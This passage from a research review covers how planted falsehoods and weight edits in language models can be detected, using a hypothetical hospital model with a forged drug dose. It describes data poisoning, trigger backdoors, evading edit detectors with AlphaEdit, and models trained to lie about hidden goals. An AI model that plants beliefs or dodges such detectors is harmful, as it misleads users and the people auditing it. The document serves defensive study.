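The first term is the share of decisions that changed from the right answer under A to the planted answer under P. The second is the average rate at which one clean model gives the right answer and the other gives the planted one. With 500 false statements per country, the smallest Qwen model moved from the true card to the planted one on 63 of 825 boards, or 7.6%. The excess was 6.4 percentage points, so about 1.3 points reflected the usual disagreement between clean models. Tian and Rizoiu treat the measure as descriptive,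 not as a formal statistical test.

They report the excess only for the two smallest models. For all eight, they report the plain difference between the poisoned model and its matched control, after 1,000 false statements per country:

| Model | Favours the false capital when asked directly | Picks the planted card (clean → poisoned) | Picks the true card (clean → poisoned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
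| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 100.0% | 1.6% → 5.6% | 88.7% → 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 97.2% | 1.8% → 4.9% | 91.4% → 87.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.4% | 2.4% → 6.8% | 84.7% → 79.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 99.6% | 0.3% → 2.7% | 99.4% → 96.1% |
| Kimi Linear 48B | 95.8% | 2.6% → 6.4% | 84.2% → 78.9% |

When asked directly, every model almost always favoured the false capital. In the game, the planted card gained only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. The program's tolerance for single errors explains only part of that gap. On a single question that separated the true capital from the planted one, the smallest poisoned model's answer matched the planted one on 42.4% of boards, compared with 27–29% for clean models.

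A more likely explanation is that the models learned the training sentences more than the facts in them. The training statements used five fixed sentence patterns, and in the direct test the models had to complete similar sentences. Training on synthetic documents that present a claim in many contexts may lead models to apply it more widely.

Poisoning also caused errors that look unrelated to the planted claim, so an investigator who looked only for "Berlin" would miss them. Gemma's accuracy in the game fell by 26.4 points, but choices of the planted card accounted for only 10.3 of those points. When the small Qwen models gave some answers consistent with Paris and others consistent with Berlin, the program could select a third card.

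### Correct answers that hide a change

After training on 500 false statements per country, the two smallest Qwen models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, so those facts would pass a direct test. In the smaller model, however, those facts accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which the choice moved from the true card to the planted one. When clean models were compared with each other, the choice moved that way on an average of only 3 boards for the same facts.

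Poisoning changed the models' probabilities a lot even where the top answer stayed the same. Before poisoning, the smallest model favoured the true capital by an average of 18.4 on a logarithmic scale, a factor of about 100 million per token. For the facts that still passed, poisoning cut this to 0.15, a factor of about 1.16. A test that records only the top answer cannot detect this change. Someone who can read the model's probabilities should therefore also record the size of the lead, much as Churina and colleagues do with $\Delta LL$.

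Even comparing probabilities can wrongly pass a poisoned model, because the comparison covers only two candidate answers and the model may write something else. Tian and Rizoiu found that for 10 of 17 false capitals a poisoned Llama wrote, it had scored the true capital above the false candidate. They found no cases where the model wrote the true capital after scoring the false one higher.

A small change to the question sometimes brings out the planted fact. One poisoned Qwen model correctly gave the euro as the currency of France, but when told to name the capital first, it wrote London and then "Pound Sterling". Across 231 such questions to three poisoned models, the answer was an attribute of the planted city 63 times when the model was told to name the capital first, and once when it was asked for the answer alone. Neither set of truthfully trained models ever gave such an answer. The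 consistency check therefore works better if the investigator first makes the model write out the fact on which the answer should depend. For the hospital's model, the investigator could ask for the dose of Arvol before the number of tablets.

Retraining a poisoned model on the truth can also leave damage. Tian and Rizoiu replaced every true statement about the targeted capitals with a false one and later trained the poisoned models on the true statements again. The models then preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, but their accuracy in the game was 10.8%, slightly worse than picking a card at random. Clean models given the same correction scored 88.4%. This result comes from three runs of one small model. Accuracy after correction was 82.7% when the poisoned data had kept the true statements alongside the false ones. In several other models, the same correction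 ruined the clean controls too. Developers who repair a poisoned model should at least test more than the answer they corrected.

### Damage that comes from the training itself

Model A also guards against blaming the falsehood for what any further training would do. Tian and Rizoiu trained Qwen3.5 9B on the claim that Beijing is the capital of Spain and, in a separate run, on the claim that the spleen is on the right side of the body. They then tested each model on the 14,042 questions of MMLU, the general-knowledge benchmark:

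| Planted claim | Starting model | After truthful training | After false training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Spain | 77.4% | 73.3% | 73.0% |
| Position of the spleen | 77.4% | 69.6% | 69.3% |
| Capital of Spain, with five worked examples in each prompt | 72.1% | 73.2% | 72.1% |

In the first two rows, the poisoned model scores 4 to 8 points below the starting model, but over 90% of that loss also appears after truthful training. Someone who compared only the poisoned and starting models might therefore mistake the loss for sabotage. The same comparison would miss the loss in the third row, where the poisoned model scores almost the same as the starting model but 1.2 points below the truthful one, a difference too large to put down to the choice of questions.

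Control models also vary between training runs. When Tian and Rizoiu repeated the capital experiment with new random seeds, one truthfully trained model scored only 61.1%, about 10 points below the poisoned model it was paired with. False statements about Spain are not a plausible explanation for the poisoned model's higher score, but a single clean run can score low by chance. A difference between two models should therefore hold up across several pairs before anyone attributes it to the false text.

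MMLU was also nearly useless for finding the planted claim. Poisoning reversed the model's preferred answer on all 12 of the researchers' own questions about where the spleen is. Only six MMLU questions mention the spleen. Two of those are about its location, and the poisoned model got both right.

*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) uses a similar control. It compares models trained on answers that rest on false outcomes of events with models trained on answers that rest on the true outcomes. The two sets of answers come from differently structured instructions, so they are less closely matched than sets that differ only in the target statements.

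### The story and the number

Tian and Rizoiu tested a claim that had actually circulated, rather than an artificial one such as a false capital. They trained a small Qwen model on the Facebook posts about 183 arson arrests in New South Wales. The paper's main text and appendix name different versions of Qwen. One control condition replaced the posts with corrected versions, and the other used neutral text. The researchers ran the training three times for each condition and gave each resulting model 12 requests for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. Ten of the requests did not mention arson.

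Models trained on the misleading posts stated that there had been arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 1 of 36 for models trained on neutral text and 3 of 36 for models trained on corrected posts. The count for the misleading posts varied between runs (5, 2 and 8 out of 12), but neither control had more than one such answer in any run.

Only seven of the 15 assertions gave the number 183, while others gave 13 or 133 arrests. An auditor who searched the answers for "183" would have missed more than half of the false accounts. A second experiment varied the count and the legal wording separately. When the passages described arson arrests but gave the true count of 24, the models asserted arrests in 58% of responses. When the passages gave 183 but used the correct legal wording, the models repeated the number in 42% of responses and never claimed arrests.

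A wrong number was poor evidence that a model had been trained on the false posts. Models trained on the corrected posts misstated the number of people charged in 18 of 36 answers, compared with 17 of 36 for models trained on the false posts. Small models often garble figures in text they have seen only a few times. The claim of arrests did separate the false condition from the controls.

The errors also affected simple decisions. Tian and Rizoiu asked the models how many people police had charged and checked whether the reply exceeded 50 or 100. The true figure, 24, exceeds neither. As training went on, the number of replies giving 183 fell from 22 of 48 to 3, but wrong decisions rose from 78 of 96 to 86, largely because the models had switched to 133. After neutral training, 68 of 96 decisions were also wrong, so the false posts account for only part of the total.

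### Measuring a deviation against clean runs

These experiments suggest a better threshold for deciding whether an answer deviates from authorised training. The earlier threshold of 0.5 for the distance $D(q)$ is arbitrary. With two clean models, the investigator can measure how far apart clean training runs usually are and count only larger distances as deviations.

Suppose the hospital still has its approved guidance file and finetunes two fresh models on it with different random seeds. On Arvol, the suspect model is 0.88 from the first clean model, and the two clean models are 0.04 apart. The excess is 0.84, which is strong evidence that the suspect model did not come from the approved file. On Delvan, the drug no model has learned about, the suspect's distance is 0.62, above the old threshold. But the two clean models are 0.60 apart because their guesses differ, so the excess is only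 0.02.

The investigator also has to choose what to compare, because a planted fact may appear in one kind of result and not the others. It can appear in a direct answer, the strength of the model's preference, free text or a decision. Any report that a model "does not deviate" on Arvol should therefore list the tests used. For the hospital, the most important test is the one closest to what clinicians do, such as asking for a full prescription.

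### Checking claims against outside records

An investigator without a clean model can check a text's claims against an independent source. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* presents an algorithm that compares the medical claims a model generates with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of relations stored as triples. The algorithm could catch about 90% of the harmful content, according to *Don't Trust Doctor LLM* on the technology site Hackster.

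Such a screen applies the truth standard automatically, so it would also flag the honest error about Corden. This helps protect patients, since both doses are dangerous. The screen depends on what the graph contains. If the graph lists the diseases that Arvol treats but not the dose, the screen cannot detect a change from 5 mg to 50 mg.

Without any outside record, that kind of change is very hard to spot. Giri, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy RAG*, built a program that screens documents before a chatbot uses them to answer a question. It looks for suspicious phrases and formatting, contradictions within and between documents, and documents that differ in meaning from the rest. They altered documents in four ways and measured how many the program caught, on questions from TruthfulQA:

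| Alteration | Share caught |
|---|---|
| An added instruction to override the text | 100% |
| An added statement that contradicts the text | 53% |
| A misleading qualification | 20% |
| A name or number swapped in place | 0% |

Each figure comes from only about 15 altered documents, so the true rate for swaps could plausibly be as high as 20%. On a second collection, of 40 rules for writing secure software, the program detected 58% of swaps because altered identifiers clashed with those in related documents, but fewer than a third of the documents it flagged for swaps had been altered. Giri and colleagues regard the failure as a limit of any method that relies on surface signs, and conclude that detecting swaps requires outside knowledge.

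The researchers' program screened documents for a chatbot to read, not training data, and they did not test whether the chatbot repeated the falsehoods. However, a developer filtering a training corpus would probably face much the same difficulty.

### Tracing an answer back to its training documents

Influence functions work in the other direction, from a suspicious answer to the text responsible for it. They estimate how the answer would change if one training document had counted slightly more. For a training document $z$ and an answer $q$, the standard form is

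$$\mathcal{I}(z,q) = -\nabla L(q)^T H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

The loss $L$ is low when the model assigns a text high probability. The gradient $\nabla L$ lists how the loss responds to a small change in each weight, and the matrix $H$ describes how the loss curves as the weights change together. A negative result means that giving $z$ more weight in training would make the answer more likely. The pharmacist could compute this for the answer "50 mg" and every document in the finetuning file, then read the documents with the most negative values. She would need the model's weights and the training data, but not a clean model. Inverting $H$ exactly is infeasible for a large model, so researchers use approximations.

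*Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks using Influence Function* (Li, 2025) tested whether influence functions can find poisoned training examples when the defender knows nothing about the attack. The poisoned examples taught T5-small, a very small language model, to call a text positive whenever it mentioned "James Bond". Li computed each training example's influence on the test texts before and after rewriting those texts, for instance by adding a negation. When a rewrite reverses a text's meaning, the influence of an ordinary example should reverse too, while the influence of a poisoned example should stay strong and unchanged because it depends on the name.

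With one kind of rewriting, the method found all the poisoned examples, but only by flagging nearly everything. Only 3.5% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, compared with 3.3% of the whole set. Combining six kinds of rewriting worked far better. One way of combining them found every poisoned example, and 66% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. Another found 91% of the poisoned examples with no false alarms.

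Li also reports that removing the detected examples restores performance, but one of the tests offers little support for this because poisoning had not lowered performance. The model's accuracy on a selection of tasks was 56.5% before finetuning, and it was the same after clean finetuning, poisoned finetuning and removal of the detected examples. In a second experiment, a code-writing model was trained to answer "James Bond always wins" to maths problems that contained the name "James Bond".

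Neither experiment involved factual recall, and both used a trigger. The detection method may not work for a false drug dose because it relies on reversing the meaning of a text. A negative film review is easy to reverse, but it is unclear what the opposite of "Arvol, 50 mg daily" would be. The basic influence calculation doesn't require a reversed text, so it is probably more useful for facts.

Computing time limits influence functions to small collections of documents. Li's calculation took up to four hours for 1,000 examples on one graphics processor. At that rate, a million documents would take about 4,000 hours, even for a model as small as T5. In the hospital's case, searching the file for the word "Arvol" would be quicker. Influence functions would be more useful if the false dose came from documents that never name the drug, such as those that use only its chemical name or describe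 its whole drug class.

If the calculation does identify the forged document, the pharmacist can try to find out who wrote it and when, which she could not have learned from the model.

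## Experiments that look for signs of alteration inside one model

A hospital that downloaded its model from a public repository may have no training documents and no clean copy to compare it with. The pharmacist can still question the model, record its activations and read its weights. To test whether that is enough to reveal an alteration, researchers have deliberately altered models and then looked for signs of the change.

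### Classifying one fact at a time

*Has this Fact been Edited?* tested the simplest approach, a classifier that labels one fact at a time as edited or unedited. The experiment used two older open models, GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion), and four editing methods. ROME and its successor MEMIT change middle layers. MEND and MALMEN mostly change the last few layers, using a second network trained in advance to predict which weight changes will produce the new answer.

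The researchers attempted 1,000 edits for each combination of model, method and question set, and kept those that still worked when they reworded the prompt. For every fact, they recorded the last layer's hidden state at the end of the prompt and the 1,000 highest probabilities for the next token. They then trained AdaBoost, an algorithm that combines many simple decision trees into one classifier, on 63 edited and 63 unedited facts.

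They report F1 scores, which combine precision $P$ (the share of flagged facts that really were edits) with recall $R$ (the share of edits that the classifier flagged):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

With equal numbers of edited and unedited facts, a classifier that flagged everything would have a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 score of 67%.

| Editing method | GPT-J, zsRE questions | GPT-J, CounterFact | GPT-2 XL, zsRE questions | GPT-2 XL, CounterFact |
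|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.0% | 90.7% | 96.6% | 92.7% |
| MEMIT | 88.7% | 77.9% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| MEND | 81.4% | 59.4% | 72.5% | 53.6% |
| MALMEN | 76.0% | 62.0% | 70.4% | 67.7% |

The classifier is good at finding ROME edits, but it does poorly with MEND and MALMEN on CounterFact, a set of false statements written for editing experiments. Three of its four scores there are lower than it would get by flagging everything, and the fourth is barely higher.

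The difference comes largely from how each editing method changes the model's confidence in its answers. ROME and MEMIT make the model unusually confident in the edited answer and leave its other answers mostly unchanged. MEND also raises its confidence in unedited answers, and MALMEN hardly changes its confidence at all. Using only the probabilities raised the MEND scores on CounterFact to 73.0% and 76.5%, but even then more than a third of the flagged facts were unedited.

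The pharmacist needs examples of known edits to train such a classifier. She has none for the suspect model, but she could make some in the public model it was built from. The researchers tested this approach by training on edits to the original GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, then looking for different edits in versions that other people had finetuned. Performance hardly dropped. For ROME edits to GPT-2 XL on zsRE, for example, the score was 95%, compared with 96.6% within one model. When the training and test edits also came from different question sets, the classifier scored 83–91% on ROME edits and 70–77% on MEMIT edits. Its scores on MALMEN edits fell to 26% and 7% when the test edits came from CounterFact.

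She would still have to guess the editing method and supply the facts to test, so the classifier is much better suited to checking an alteration she already suspects than to searching the whole model. The best result in the table means a false-alarm rate of about 1.4%, and the MEMIT result for GPT-J on CounterFact means about 20%. In the earlier calculation for 100 million facts, a rate of 1% was enough to hide 900 altered facts among a million false alarms.

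### Reading the planted answer from the weights

*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces EditScope, a method that doesn't need a list of suspected facts. It tries to recover the planted object from the edited weight matrix alone. It gives the model the same five meaningless tokens every time, swaps in one edited matrix after another, and trains a single layer until the model outputs the object each edit planted. The researchers trained it on 600 edits and tested it on new ones.

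For ROME edits, EditScope identified the right object in 91–99% of cases across four models, including Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. On relations absent from its training, its accuracy was at least 87%. It was right over 99% of the time for MEND, which had been hard for the earlier classifier. For MEMIT, its accuracy was 91% on Qwen and 66% on Mistral 7B.

If somebody had used ROME to edit the hospital's model, EditScope might output "50 mg", but it would not name the drug. Youssef and colleagues trained a separate classifier to identify the edited relation. It was right 92–99% of the time when choosing between two relations, and 27–65% of the time when choosing among thirty, where guessing would be right less than 4% of the time. With both results, the pharmacist could check every drug for which the model gives a dose of 50 mg.

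EditScope's accuracy was only 2–3% on edits made with AlphaEdit, and below 1% on new relations. AlphaEdit is a newer method that confines its changes to directions that should not disturb the knowledge the editor wants to keep. Youssef and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to AlphaEdit making the planted object less dominant in the weights. An attacker who knows about EditScope could therefore easily evade it by using AlphaEdit.

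All 600 training edits started from the clean model, but an investigator who has that model can subtract its weights from the suspect model's and see the change directly. Without it, she would have to make training edits in the suspect model or a related public one, and her accuracy could be lower.

### Undoing an edit without knowing what it was

The same weights can sometimes give back the original answer. Any matrix can be written as a sum of simple rank-one matrices, ordered from the strongest to the weakest:

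$$W' = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^T, \qquad \sigma_1 \geq \sigma_2 \geq \dots \geq \sigma_r$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the strength of each component, and $u_i$ and $v_i$ are its directions. ROME changes the weights by adding a rank-one matrix, which should appear among the strongest components if it is strong enough to override a fact. In GPT-2 XL the strongest component was almost parallel to ROME's change, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. In Llama 3 the similarity was only 0.20, and the edit was spread over several components.

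Youssef and colleagues therefore removed the $k$ strongest components and kept the rest:

$$\tilde{W} = \sum_{i=k+1}^{r} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^T$$

These are their best results for ROME:

| Model | Components removed | Original next token returns | Planted answer remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 11 | 94.5% | 1.3% |
| GPT-J | 14 | 80.0% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 | 80.0% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13 | 62.9% | 26.1% |

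The researchers could pick the best $k$ because they knew the original answers, although the exact number made little difference above about ten. Removing the components did not damage Llama 3's performance on six language tasks. Reversing AlphaEdit edits required removing far more components. Removing 475 from GPT-2 XL restored 81% of the original answers, and removing 2,162 from Llama 3 restored 64%. After 1,000 simultaneous MEMIT edits, the best restoration rates were between 47% and 67%.

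Removing components of a weight matrix also helps to show whether anyone edited it. Youssef and colleagues had models continue 100 unrelated Wikipedia passages by five tokens, repeating each passage with 0 to 15 components removed, and counted the distinct continuations. GPT-J produced an average of 2.46 per passage after an edit and 1.37 without one. For Llama 3, the averages were 1.84 and 1.36. A tester doesn't need to suspect a particular fact to use this method, but would need to know the normal figure for the model. The difference in averages also doesn't show how often an unedited model would fail the test.

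In the GPT models, the other layers could serve as a reference, because editing made the rows of the changed matrix point in noticeably more similar directions than the rows in any unedited layer. Editing had no such effect in Llama 3.

### Edits that suppress a fact without erasing it

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, asked whether different edits depend on the same weights. They trained a mask $K$, a grid of ones and zeros that switches individual weights off:

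$$\hat{W} \odot K$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that each weight in the edited matrix $\hat{W}$ is multiplied by the matching entry of $K$. Holmov and colleagues trained the mask to make the original answer more likely than the planted one, while switching off few weights and keeping the model's other outputs close to those of the clean model. For ROME, they trained a single mask on 3,000 different edits, then tested it on 1,700 edits of other facts with the same ten relations.

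They trained a separate mask for each of three models with each editing method, ROME and MEMIT. The masks switched off 4.5–15.3% of the weights in one edited layer. With the masks applied, the original answer became more likely than the planted one for 82–90% of the training edits and 68–82% of the new ones. In 60–78% of the new cases, the model produced the exact next token that the clean model would have chosen.

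A mask that works on facts it wasn't trained on can't have memorised the right answers, so the original facts must still be somewhere in the model. Holmov and colleagues found that in GPT-2 XL, the layer that ROME edits produced a signal about 35 times its usual strength. Attention in the later layers concentrated on that signal, while the later MLPs contributed about as much as before. The mask removed the excess attention. On this account, ROME and MEMIT suppress a fact without erasing it, which would explain why their edits rarely carry over to related facts.

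Holmov and colleagues call the mechanism necessary for editing because ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38% when they kept the mask in place during the edit. "Necessary" is too strong, since more than a third of the edits still worked. They also did not test AlphaEdit, MEND or MALMEN.

The pharmacist could use a mask trained on a public version of the model as a test. If applying the mask changed the model's dose for Arvol from 50 mg to 5 mg, she would have reason to suspect an edit, and 5 mg would be a candidate for the original answer. She would first need to know how often the mask changes unedited answers.

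### How deeply a model holds a planted claim

All of these methods look for a concentrated change to a few matrices. Finetuning on synthetic documents changes a model through ordinary training, and *Has this Fact been Edited?* leaves it to future work. The alternative is to ask whether the model treats the planted claim as it treats the things it learned in pre-training. Slocum and colleagues call this belief depth and divide it into three parts:

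- **Generality:** the model uses the claim in related tasks, even when nobody mentions it.
- **Robustness:** the model keeps to the claim when somebody challenges it or asks it to check itself.
- **Internal representation:** the activations for the claim resemble those for true statements.

They planted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, and sorted them by how plausible the model was likely to find them beforehand:

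| Class | Example | What the claim contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing in the training data, which ends earlier |
| Before the knowledge cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports in the training data, but no basic knowledge |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge, on closer inspection |
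| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Elementary science |

For each claim, they compared three methods. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts and they used the one that worked best. For AlphaEdit, they split the description of the false world into single-sentence edits. For SDF, they used the 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 web pages described earlier.

For example, in the generality tests for the claim that bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, Slocum and colleagues never asked the model for the temperature. They asked it to write code for a smart oven, answer a question about safety rules in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out. Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each response fitted 450°F or 350°F better, and they left out responses that did not clearly fit either.

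Prompted models and SDF models usually responded as if the planted claims were true, except for the egregious ones. AlphaEdit did badly, often getting one consequence of a claim into the model without the others, and adding more rewordings of each edit didn't help. So although EditScope doesn't detect AlphaEdit's edits, related questions may well expose them. The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, though, because its designers built it for single facts and Slocum and colleagues used it to plant whole stories. A changed drug dose is closer to the kind of edit it does well.

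The robustness tests begin with an open question about cakes and then add pressure. In one test, the model is told that it has just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, it has to find the error in a text that recommends baking at 450°F. In the hardest test, a second model argues with it for four turns and points out contradictions.

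Prompted models often gave up the claim. SDF models mostly kept it, and some tried to persuade their opponent with details from the synthetic documents. The main exception was egregious claims, where the results depended on the question. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false when it appeared in a text. An investigator who suspects that a model was trained on an implausible claim should therefore ask the model to criticise the claim as well as to answer questions about it.

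Slocum and colleagues also tested whether SDF models were only pretending to believe that the false world was real. For comparison, they told an unaltered model to pretend. It did well on direct questions, but its score dropped when they told it to scrutinise its own reasoning. The SDF models' scores dropped only slightly under the same instruction.

Letting Qwen3 32B, another model trained with SDF, reason for up to about 1,200 tokens did not consistently weaken the planted claims. In one transcript, its reasoning included the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F, but it still answered 450°F. Asking a model to double-check its answer is therefore a poor test for this kind of tampering.

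### What makes a planted claim take hold

How deeply a model absorbs a false claim depends on how varied the documents containing it are. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and changed only the number of different instructions used to write them. A model trained on paraphrases of a single description answered direct questions about as well as one trained on fully varied documents, but it applied the claim much less in related tasks. This fits Tian and Rizoiu's experiment with false capitals, where five fixed sentence patterns changed the model's direct answers far more than its decisions. A consistency check should therefore work better against an attacker who copies one forged page thousands of times than against one who writes many kinds of document.

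Replacing the invented experts and institutions in the documents with famous ones, or removing them altogether, did not change how strongly the model adopted the claim. The model generally adopted a claim with 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and additional documents helped with egregious claims.

The plausibility of a planted claim strongly affected how well it held, and investigators can measure plausibility in advance. Slocum and colleagues recorded the probability that the unaltered model assigned to the false option in multiple-choice questions. This probability accounted for about 60% of the variation between claims on most of their measures. Planted claims held equally well or better as model size increased from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, and GPT-4.1 took them up very strongly.

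### What truth probes can separate

The third part of belief depth is about activations. A truth probe computes the probability that a statement is true from the model's hidden state $h$:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ so that $\hat{p}$ is high for true statements and low for false ones. Slocum and colleagues trained their standard probe on 200 general-knowledge questions with right and wrong answers, then applied it to the planted claims. For the cake, they gave the probe one statement with 350°F as the answer and another with 450°F. The planted claim passes if the probe labels 450°F true and 350°F false.

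The truth probe classified most claims as true, except the egregious ones, whether they came from SDF or from a prompt. If the hospital's model had learned the dose of Arvol from varied synthetic documents, a standard truth probe would probably classify 50 mg as true. The probe's results are limited as evidence of belief, because it also classified prompted claims as true that the same models dropped when somebody argued with them.

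The adversarial probe is a harder test for the planted claims. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in one copy of Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 topics they had not altered. For each of the 60 topics, they trained a probe on the other 59 to separate true statements from false ones, with the planted falsehoods labelled as false, and then tested it on the topic left out. They included the true implants to stop the probe from simply learning to recognise synthetic training.

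This probe identified most of the planted falsehoods, but it missed all the claims dated after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five plausible claims dated before it. Slocum and colleagues conclude that no linear probe could separate these claims from genuine knowledge. This slightly overstates the evidence, since a different training set might have produced a better probe, and the model was fairly small. But for each planted falsehood, the probe had been trained on 19 others from the same model, correctly labelled, which an investigator would not have. Since it still missed these claims, the pharmacist is unlikely to do better without such examples.

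Where the probe succeeded, it may have detected something other than disbelief. Slocum and colleagues analysed it with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into simpler features. The probe relied on features for truth and falsehood, but also on features that respond to hypothetical scenarios and to how normal a text seems. The synthetic documents also contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do. The probe may have detected that these documents presented the planted claims as astonishing, and a model can represent a claim as astonishing while treating it as true.

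The pharmacist might not care about the difference, because she wants to know whether somebody planted the dose, whether or not the model treats it as true. But a probe that detects the documents' style would also flag Besten's correct new dose if the hospital had used similar documents to teach it to the model. The probe could also miss a forged dose taught in plain prose.

Arvol is also a bad case for her because the false dose is plausible. The drug is obscure and 50 mg is an ordinary amount for a tablet, so the false dose is closer to the golfer example than to the law of gravity. Delvan came onto the market after pre-training, so the model has nothing that a planted dose would contradict. Probes are probably most likely to miss the doses that an attacker could plant most easily.

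### Side effects that a chat window can reveal

Training on one subject tends to make a model bring it up too often. Slocum and colleagues taught a model a false account of how Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, won approval. When asked what to consider before a career in healthcare policy, the model mentioned Relyvrio. The web pages and tags in the usual SDF recipe made such mentions much rarer, though still somewhat more common than in the unaltered model.

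They also asked models directly to name the subject of their training. Without the two precautions, the web pages and the tags, a model told that some of its training was false could sometimes name the subject. It did so about equally often when told the training was true, so it was reporting what surfaced readily in its output rather than what it considered false. With both precautions, models could almost never name the subject in one reply, but a second model that questioned them for four turns got better results.

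The most effective question was whether the model had any surprising or unconventional beliefs, and it often brought out the planted claim. The pharmacist can easily ask it without access to the weights. However, the question works because of the surprised tone of the documents, which Slocum and colleagues advise researchers to avoid when they build test models, and an attacker could avoid that tone too.

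*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* describes another side effect. The researchers had models complete the sentence "Is *e* real or fictional? It is", with the name of a real or made-up thing in place of *e*, and measured

$$\text{separation} = \bar{p}_{\text{real}} - \bar{p}_{\text{fictional}}$$

where each $\bar{p}$ is the average probability of "real" over 24 names. A perfect model scores 1. Models that had gone through SDF on a single false fact lost much of their ability to tell real things from invented ones, although their scores on three standard benchmarks stayed within the margin of error. This could make a cheap first test of a suspect model. But honest training on synthetic documents might have the same effect, so a low score would only be a reason to look further.

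### When it is fair to say that a model believes something

A model that gives the planted dose of Arvol may have come to treat 50 mg as correct, or it may still treat 5 mg as correct and have learned to say 50 mg. In the second case, a lie detector might expose the planted answer. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) defines a lie as a false statement by a model that believes it to be false, and points out that a model finetuned to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise.

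Cooney and colleagues looked at seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. Results from tests on such models, good or bad, are therefore hard to interpret. The team built 13 models of their own from two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen, and used the reasoning these models write before answering as evidence of belief. One model learned that its user was a woman. When asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it reasoned that it needed feminine word endings and used them, but it denied knowing the user's gender when asked directly.

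Cooney and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on lies and on honest answers, for which 0.5 is chance. Detectors that use activations or output probabilities scored 0.81 to 0.85 when models lied because a prompt told them to, but 0.50 to 0.65 on models trained to lie. Another model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers accepted only test cases with beliefs that appeared in that reasoning.

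They acknowledge that this problem is general, because showing that a model secretly believes something is already a form of lie detection. A test can therefore include only lies that some method has detected. They distinguish the weak hope that lie detectors will be one useful tool among many from the strong hope that detectors could support a claim such as "this model does not believe it has that goal" with 95% confidence. They think the strong hope is well out of reach for current methods.

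In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) got much better results from probes in the same setting. Their probes read many layers and tokens at once and were trained on 163,016 transcripts, labelled by whether the model states something it has reason to consider false. In one test, two models denied having a certain hidden goal, but only one had it. With the written reasoning removed, the best probe separated the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 0.995. It caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials. The poor results in *Did you lie?* therefore seem to come at least partly from Cooney and colleagues' probes, and not from a fundamental limit.

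Hollinsworth and colleagues also set out when they will say that a model believes a statement. Any one of these is enough:

1. The conversation so far contains clear evidence for the statement, such as a search result.
2. The model states it when they remove whatever pressure might have led it to say the opposite.
3. The model did well in training on text that it could predict only by taking the statement to be true.

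Under the third criterion, the hospital's model believes the Arvol dose is 50 mg, because it learned to predict documents that give that dose. It also believes the dose is 5 mg, which it learned from earlier pages, unless the later training cancels the earlier. If it now believes 50 mg rather than 5 mg, the planted answer is sincere and a lie detector should not flag it. The detector should even flag "5 mg", because Hollinsworth and colleagues count a true statement as a knowing falsehood if the model believes the opposite. Removing pressure doesn't help either, because nobody is pressing the model to say 50 mg.

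Lie detection is more promising when the model retains the old fact alongside the new one, as Holmov and colleagues found after edits with ROME and MEMIT. Even then, detecting a lie would not show who caused it. The *Telling FIBS* probes also detected deception in well-known open models that lie about politically sensitive topics under pressure, and a developer may have intended those answers.

### Training a model to pass the tests

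All of these criteria become less useful once someone optimises a model against them. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* gives an example. The goal was a single model that would accept any false fact placed in a special tag in its prompt. The researchers finetuned Qwen3 8B on synthetic documents about thousands of false facts, with each document preceded by its fact in the tag, and then tested new facts. A response counted towards the belief rate if the model acted on the fact without mentioning the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the rate rose from 0.09 in the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000.

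They also looked inside the model with a Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens that translates activations in the middle layers into words. They counted how often words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared while the model answered. When the prompt contained a false fact, these words were common in the original model but about as rare in the trained model as they were for true facts. An ordinary SDF model similarly registered false facts in general as false, but not the one it had been trained on. The lens may therefore miss a planted falsehood even when it detects others.

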